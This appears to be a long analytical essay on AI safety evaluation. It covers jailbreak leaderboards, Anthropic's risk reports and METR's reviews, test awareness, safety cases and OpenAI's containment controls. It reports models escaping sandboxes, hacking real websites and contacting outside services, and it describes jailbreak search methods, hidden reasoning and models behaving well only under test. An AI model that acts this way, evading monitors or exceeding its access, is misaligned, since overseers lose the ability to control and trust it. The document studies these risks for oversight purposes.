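(*S*/*n*) × (1/*p*) ≥ (*S*/*n*) × (*n*/3) = *S*/3

If the $5,000 search of Gemini had found nothing, the expected cost of a jailbreak would have been at least about $1,700. A tester who spent ten times as much and still found nothing could claim a minimum ten times as high, so the minimum depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's strength. It also applies only to the average attacker, and a lucky one could succeed on the first attempt.

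FAR.AI also uses the rule of three for its estimate of more than $14,000, but with a modelled *S* in place of the money actually spent. It multiplies the price of a request by the number of requests per variant and the number of variants, adjusts for near-duplicates, and divides by three. The result is $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, which implies a search cost of about $43,000.

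The limit for Grok in biology depends heavily on how spending is counted. The random search of Grok cost about $3,700 across five domains and found no universal jailbreak in biology, so dividing actual spending by three gives a limit of at most $1,200. The published limit is $14,200. It barely changes when the attacker screens variants first, so it seems to include the cost of all 103 requests even for variants that would fail the first eight. Counting only eight requests per variant would lower it to about $1,100.

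The announcement compares $58 with $14,000 and concludes that robustness varied by more than a hundredfold, but the first figure is an average of real spending and the second is a modelled limit. For an attacker who does not screen, the model puts Grok at $719 to $954, so the gap is at least 15 to 20 times. Success rates in the random search differ by a similar factor, with 6.3% being 21 times the 0.3% limit. The expert variants suggest a gap of over a hundredfold (77% against 0.6%) if we treat them as a random sample. The real gap may be larger still, but random search alone cannot establish that.

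### Attacks drawn in a different way

Both limits hold only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In FAR.AI's own data on Gemini, for example, 1.8% of random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. Both sets used the same techniques, and the expert did not tailor the variants to any model. Random search predicted well which models and domains the expert would have more success with, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but it predicted the expert's success rate very poorly.

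Other testers had already broken some of the models that passed. The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 and broken an earlier version of the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak. In May, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Obtaining one plan does not require a universal jailbreak, so this is compatible with FAR.AI's results for Claude and GPT, but one plan could still lead to serious harm.

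Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which had defeated most of the published defences described earlier. They note that these attacks are especially effective against the most robust models, but need a separate search for each model and would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards. Three 40-hour weeks at $125 an hour would cost $15,000, about the same as the published limit for random search, and the expert would be much more likely than random search to find a jailbreak.

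Even so, Gleave has become more optimistic. He spent a decade working on attacks of this kind and mostly believed defenders would lose. He now thinks they can win when the attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep cooperating without triggering any monitor.

### A floor that cannot certify a model

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. "Reasonable" and "easily discovered" are open to interpretation, but the leaderboard provides a clear sign of failure, which is a single variant that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

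A model that fails has a demonstrated weakness, however many other attacks it refuses. Its developer cannot say that nobody knows how to do better, because two rival models withstood the same attacks and the standard relies on defences that companies already use and have described publicly, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning. A model that passes has withstood 1,500 static attacks out of more than 100 million. It may still fail against an adaptive attack or one that FAR.AI did not think of, so Timm and colleagues do not treat a pass as a certificate of security.

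A minimum standard like this could be useful to a government department choosing a chatbot, because it rules out the weakest products cheaply. It will lose value if developers learn to pass the test without making their products more secure. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems, but they could now block those particular variants and leave similar ones working. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the test. However, a later round will need attacks the developers have not seen if it is to test more than whether they blocked the known ones. The team plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

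The leaderboard doesn't count false positives, so a model that refused every request would pass. Caution may explain part of Fable 5's result. Its filters blocked every plain harmful request before the model could answer, and when Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and sent it to a weaker model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also passed, and its filters blocked less than 3% of the plain chemical requests in advance, so a model can apparently pass without blocking almost everything in advance. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones.

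The team also did not check whether the answers were correct. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but later work at Anthropic found that this loss has nearly disappeared in newer models. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI measured how widely a jailbreak works and how cheaply someone can find it, but not how much the answers would add to what an attacker could already do. His objection doesn't explain why attacks that failed against two competitors worked on Gemini. Anthropic credited its own result to sustained investment in safeguards, while OpenAI and Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not comment.

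FAR.AI is independent of the companies it ranked, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that it tests models before release for many leading developers. That work gives it expertise and also a reason to stay on good terms with them, so it would help if another organisation repeated the comparison.

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on each of 54 models. In November, that chance for chemical requests was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures cannot be compared with FAR.AI's, because a single success is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on three quarters of a domain.

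An attacker who can choose between models will also pick the one whose safeguards are easiest to break, provided it is capable enough to help. In July, someone seeking help with explosives could use Grok instead of trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. FAR.AI has left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, until it can settle on a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

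## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

FAR.AI could attack Grok and Claude because anyone can buy access to them. But that access doesn't show outsiders how a company uses the models it keeps to itself, how much those models speed up its research, or whether its filters run on everyone's conversations. The public mostly has to take the company's word on these questions. Anthropic gives its account in long risk reports, and since 2025 it has let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, review parts of these reports.

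### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards. Staff test new models, decide whether they have crossed a threshold, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for how the company plans to use the models. Anthropic publishes a system card on each model's capabilities when it releases the model. It also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report considers capabilities, behaviour and safeguards together and rates the remaining risk in words such as "low" or "very low".

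One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people less time to find faults in each new model before the next one arrives. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026, which has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more computing power or some other input, caused the increase.

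In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the original idea behind such thresholds was for a company to commit in advance to do one thing if another happened. But someone still has to decide whether it has happened. Even a threshold as specific as "twice as fast" requires the company to choose how to measure progress, which earlier period to compare it with and how sure it needs to be. The company bound by the threshold therefore makes choices that affect whether it counts as crossed.

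### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They considered whether the company's models might work against their developers, for example by planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. They concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

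For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from earlier tests. In writing and in interviews, it also answered questions such as how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report and answered some of the objections, the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

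The main dispute was about hidden reasoning. Models write out intermediate steps as they work, and Anthropic argued that a model with a harmful plan would leave signs of it in those steps. METR replied that a simple harmful inclination might not need written steps, so Opus 4 could in theory act on one "instinctively" without the tests revealing it, though METR thought this unlikely in practice. METR also objected to Anthropic's citing the model's vulnerability to prompt injection as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, since a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

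METR's most general criticism was that the report did not make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Popper would have asked for the same thing, because a company that says the risk is "very low" has not yet said what observations would change its mind.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed the risk from sabotage was very low but not negligible, and again gave METR an unredacted version. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was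 more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is relevant evidence because millions of real conversations are harder for a model to mistake for a test. But it became available only after release, so a company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on the arguments that METR found weak.

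### The May 2026 review

METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic again shared non-public material with METR, which wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

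The weak step was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys of this kind.

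Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and none says yes. If they are a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes is about 18%, by the same arithmetic that FAR.AI used for jailbreaks it did not find. Even a survey of the whole company would only measure what staff believe, so it would not correct any misjudgment they share.

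METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research before then, and that might also be dangerous. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have detected this risk.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. This second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeats the judgement that the support was inadequate.

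METR's agreement is enough for judging whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but the criticism matters more for judging whether Anthropic's method works. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument could have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

### Whether research had sped up twofold

The second risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests of research ability to be told apart.

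METR reviewed the two subjects separately and on very different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it but did neither, and they changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

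METR had far more information for the section on automated research. It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR could not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it did not ask to.

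In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, apparently the twofold one.

The dispute is about how Anthropic worded one estimate in its public report. As Brinsa recounts, the company acknowledged there that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more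 informative than "less than two".

The public wording was true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it sounded like a finding that the company was below the threshold. In the private version, Anthropic said it might well be above. Anthropic has good reasons to keep some training data from competitors, but it is hard to see how the admission of doubt would have helped competitors, and the private wording became public within three months anyway.

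METR made a separate estimate with data up to October, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is read as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is between a third and a little over a half. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The measurement was too imprecise to show whether the company was above or below 2.

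With numbers like these, the answer depends on the burden of proof. If a threshold counts as crossed only when the evidence shows that it probably has been, Anthropic's reading in August was defensible. If the threshold is an early warning, a real possibility of having crossed it should be enough to trigger it, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" seems to fit the second reading better, because a company whose research was already close to twice as fast, and still accelerating, should have expected to pass the threshold soon.

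In its broader assessment, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

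Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

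### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a much simpler failure. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the report's most serious disclosure.

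Anthropic's bounties measured how hard it was to get past an active classifier, so even a good result could not have revealed that no classifier was running on some traffic.

A safeguard's strength and its presence have to be multiplied together. If dangerous requests pass through a classifier a share *c* of the time, and the classifier blocks a share *s* of those, the share blocked overall is

*c* × *s*

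Suppose a company's classifier checks only 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 99% of those it checks. It then blocks about 89% overall. Improving the classifier so that it blocks 99.9% of what it checks would raise the total to about 90%, while running the original one on every request would raise it to 99%. These figures assume that attackers don't know which requests go unchecked. An attacker who does know can send only those, and the classifier will block none of them.

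Checking that a classifier is in place doesn't require skilled attackers. Each day, a company can use every route into the model to send a harmless request that the classifier should always block, and raise an alarm if any of them gets an answer. This test can show that the classifier is running, though not that it would catch every harmful request.

The gap made an earlier conclusion too favourable. It was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company later retroactively made its rating for known biological and chemical weapons less favourable. METR's reviews that spring covered sabotage and automated research, so they were unlikely to catch a fault in the biological filters. The gap does not show that anyone misused the model. Contractors are not anonymous members of the public, and most of their chats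 probably had nothing to do with biology.

Anthropic found the fault itself and published it. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the report, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad but would not have expected the company to reveal them, and that the report had on balance improved his opinion of Anthropic. That seems fair, because if readers trusted a company less each time it reported a fault, its competitors would learn to report none. Still, the disclosure shows that Anthropic was willing to publish a fault it knew about, and it took eleven months to notice this one.

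### Why honest self-assessment fails

The missing filter could have gone unnoticed without anyone being dishonest. The people who assessed biological risk in February probably believed that the filters were running everywhere. When the people who build a system also assess it, they tend to share assumptions that nobody thinks to check. Schneier's law describes the same problem for cipher designers, and people who test their own safety prompts have it too.

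A risk report's structure can contain such assumptions without stating them. In August, Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely or that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. Mowshowitz objects that this is reassuring only if the eight are a fair sample of what could go wrong, and they aren't, because the company prepared for these eight in particular. He compares them unfavourably with a held-out test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training to see how a model handles new cases.

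A company has commercial reasons to find that it has not crossed a threshold. If it finds that it has, it may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a product, and it may alarm its customers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a researcher who wants to be fair may check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. If several people each do this a little, the report's conclusion can be "not yet by a factor of 2" without anyone deciding to mislead.

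Anthropic also writes the thresholds it interprets. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new wording for the thresholds on AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the research threshold is harder to understand but acceptable, while the one for novel weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Experience may well justify such changes, since nobody could have written perfect thresholds years in advance. But Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold and seemed harmless, any leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a company enforces a threshold only when it agrees with the result, the threshold adds little to the company's own judgement.

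Some tests have also stopped being useful because new models all get nearly full marks, so the scores no longer show how much more capable the latest one is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure, so the problem extends beyond Anthropic.

When tests saturate, companies rely on staff impressions, which can be very inaccurate. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast. Both could be true, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for a computer. But a risk report based on staff impressions would differ greatly from one based on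 measurements.

There is still a strong case for companies assessing themselves. Employees use unreleased models all day, while METR's reviewers could only read about them. Anthropic's staff know which logs exist and what a strange number in them probably means. They can also work faster. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared 83 days after the report and 113 days after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had newer models. If a company waited for outside review before each decision, it would often have replaced the model by the time it decided.

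The missing filter also supports this case, because an outsider attacking Claude through a normal account would never have found it. So self-assessment is probably necessary, but a reader who has only the company's report cannot tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

### What the reviewers could not do

An outside reviewer helps with this only if the company cannot decide what the reviewer sees and says. Anthropic had some control over both, though the amount varied between reviews. In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft of the summary and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, which METR approved. In October, Anthropic had a veto. In November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected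 the findings.

That last right is more valuable than it may look. A company's veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows the company could block a harsh enough review. If readers know what kind of information is missing and how much it matters, they can at least discount the conclusion accordingly.

Readers had to discount the November assessment heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another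 expert might have read it differently, and no other expert outside the company can check. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting sensitive details that could speed up other labs. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and may be a good one if faster research is itself the danger. The 2026 attacks on elliptic curves were kept secret for a similar reason, which also made that work harder for outsiders to check.

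The redactions in the first review were much less of a problem. In October 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment on each planned cut. METR considered how much Anthropic wanted to remove, whether its reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found the cuts small and justified. It also recommended summarising some material about differences between models, which Anthropic did. The same procedure would have been useful for the sentence about a factor of two.

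METR also depended on the company's good faith. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its review and asked the company to confirm them. The answers remain unpublished. A written assurance makes it harder to mislead a reviewer by accident or omission, and a false one would be serious if it came out. But METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review. The eleven-month gap raises a different problem, because Anthropic could have sincerely said that its filters were running and been wrong.

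METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it says it uses significant amounts of free computing from them, in the form of tokens. It depends on the companies more for access. Unless a law compels an audit, a company can stop inviting a reviewer it finds too harsh. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a joint exercise in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies shaped its process, which included an option for a company to leave quietly. Readers therefore cannot learn much from the absence of a company's name.

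On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for outside review. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that six people from METR received company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

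Giving METR employee-level access to Anthropic's systems removes some of the worst problems with outside review. Reviewers who can search the systems do not have to guess which documents to ask for, and they might discover that a filter is off. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that this access also raises questions about independence. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Reviewers who work at its desks, on its computers and with its permission do depend on it to some extent, and they may come to share the assumptions they are there to question. The access is probably worth that risk, as long as other reviewers work from outside. Anthropic is also working with two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

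Reviewers with more access may also have more to leave out of their public reviews, so access alone does not solve the problem of secrecy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that scientists should have to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on difficult questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can check the reasoning, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly reviewer. Cotra also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so reviewers should spend more effort producing new evidence than checking what companies have written.

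METR's own experience supports letting others see the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration until it saw Anthropic's data. The team was right to change its mind in response. But its earlier view was that of experts who had followed the subject closely using only public information, and most readers of the November assessment still have only public information.

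### Models that recognise a test

Even a reviewer with complete access would have trouble relying on the tests, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, or test awareness. Signs of a test can include an implausibly convenient temptation, an invented company or a task that resembles a published benchmark. Even a model with no long-term plan may behave differently when tested. If training has rewarded it for behaving well in situations that look like tests, it may have learned to behave well only in those situations.

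This was METR's main objection in March, and it affects how much a good result is worth. In an invented example, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. Their test catches a misaligned model 90% of the time and always passes a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that a misaligned model would recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave perfectly. It would pass with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

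(0.1 × 0.82)/(0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

The evaluators ran the same test and got the same result, but learned almost nothing. More tests would help if the model recognised them only by luck, but not if the same clues revealed that each one was a test.

Anthropic accepts in its August report that test awareness undermines its alignment assessment, but argues that it does so only partly. The company also lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still underestimates the effect. He argues that a dangerous model is also more likely to hide the danger in tests, so the tests are least reliable in the case that matters most. The report also includes a review of its argument by Claude, which raised a related worry about the training process. That review cannot settle the question, because Claude is the model under assessment and could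 hide problems there too.

Evaluators often look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. METR made this point about simple reasoning in 2025, when it warned that the risk was greater if training put pressure on what models wrote. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to leave out whatever the graders dislike. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure during training, to an extent Mowshowitz describes as "quite a lot".

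Models can also mistake real life for a test. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In its September account of these and later incidents, the company wrote that it had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. So a model's beliefs about its situation can affect its behavior in either direction.

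The best remedy is to monitor models in real use, where most situations are genuine. Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company, and METR gave weight to the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use. But monitoring can miss misbehavior, and a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may show no sign of it for a long time.

Cryptographers have never had to deal with this, because AES turns the same block and key into the same output whether a student is checking a textbook example or a bank is moving money. The cipher cannot detect when it is being tested, so an attack that fails in a laboratory is evidence about the cipher the bank uses. Evaluators of a language model first have to show that the model they tested behaves like the one people use, even when both have the same parameters.

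## Safety cases, audits and the laws that rely on company frameworks

METR's broadest criticism of Anthropic's first risk report was that readers could not tell which evidence was critical to the conclusion. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power try to avoid this problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. Some laws now require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and researchers have proposed audits to check the companies' claims.

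### A small safety case

A safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is about the system, and the sub-claims below it, if all true, should make the top claim true. Each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a test result, or on a stated but untested assumption.

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that people without expert training cannot get reliable, detailed help with biological weapons from its public chatbot. The developer relies on a classifier, and its argument has four branches.

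| Branch | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The classifier checks every conversation | Every day, staff use each route into the model to send a harmless request that the classifier should block | One of these requests gets an answer |
| Strength | A skilled team needs more than 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak | Five outside teams made adaptive attacks for 200 hours each and found none | A team finds one sooner |
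| Response | Staff notice and block a new jailbreak within three days | In unannounced drills, staff caught a tester who was using a deliberately unrepaired jailbreak | A jailbreak keeps working for longer |
| Access | Attackers can reach the model only through the developer's service | None (this is an assumption) | Someone steals or leaks the model's parameters |

If anyone observed something in the last column, the argument would no longer support the claim that the chatbot is safe, though the chatbot would not necessarily be dangerous. The developer would have to repair the safeguard or find another argument.

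The branches also have to support the top claim when combined. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every two months and staff take three days to block each one. Some jailbreak would then work for about 18 days a year, or 5% of the time. The strength and response branches could both be true, but a patient attacker would still get help. The developer would have to explain why that is acceptable or weaken the top claim.

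Doubts about separate branches add up. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities that each sub-claim is false, and *q* is the probability that the top claim is false even though all four sub-claims are true, then

P(top claim is false) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *q*

If an argument has four branches, with a 5% doubt about each and a 10% chance that something has been left out, the doubt about its conclusion is at most 30%. The true figure may be lower, but the argument can guarantee only 70% confidence in its conclusion, even though each branch is 95% certain.

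### What an argument can hide

Defenders of safety cases say that attack results mean little without an argument. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a bounty, as happened with Anthropic's newest classifiers, concluding that the product is safe enough still requires assuming that the classifiers in use are the version tested, that they run on all the relevant traffic, and that real attackers will not try much harder. A safety case puts these assumptions in writing so that others can dispute them.

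The opposing worry is that a persuasive argument can make an untested step look like a finding. In the example, five teams failed, and the developer concluded that a skilled team needs more than 200 hours. But if the five teams are a random sample of skilled teams, the 95% upper limit on the share that would succeed within 200 hours is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

The evidence is genuine but gives little support to the sub-claim. A reader could easily miss this when every box in the evidence column is filled.

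A missing branch of a safety argument is even harder to notice. When Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, an argument about the strength of the classifiers could have been correct in every line and still led to the wrong conclusion about the contractors' conversations if it left out whether the filters were running.

Aviation has had the same trouble with safety cases. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. An official inquiry concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, but that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

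A safety case is probably most useful before testing, when it can serve as a list of claims to try to refute. If a company writes one afterwards to justify a decision it has already made, its staff have little reason to look for what the case leaves out.

### OpenAI's account of its safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its models from training to release. It follows a July incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

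The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. During research it relies mainly on restriction and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm.

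OpenAI does not present this as a finished safety case. In its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it acknowledged that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

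One claim in the November account is unusually easy to test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The system halts output in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher's program having its own stop function. The delay occurs because the system stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

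A reviewer with access could choose jobs at random, order halts without warning and time them. One halt that took 40 seconds would refute the claim. If 300 halts all took less than 35 seconds, the reviewer could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of halts are slower than that. The reviewer could also switch off Control Room to test OpenAI's statement that model output stops if the system fails.

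The random sample would miss any job that is not on Control Room's list. To find those jobs, the reviewer would have to compare the list with a separate record of which machines are running models.

Even if the claim is true, it covers only the last step in stopping a model. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second switch would have saved little time. But speed matters for large jobs. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds that many agents could do about 97 agent-hours of work.

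Other claims are much harder to test. OpenAI expects that if one layer of protection fails, the others will prevent the harm, reduce it or warn staff in time to intervene. Almost any outcome fits one of these descriptions. The September incident fits because monitors raised an alarm and staff stepped in, even though the model had already reached the internet. A claim that staff will cut off any escaped model within ten minutes would be easier to test, and the incident would have refuted it.

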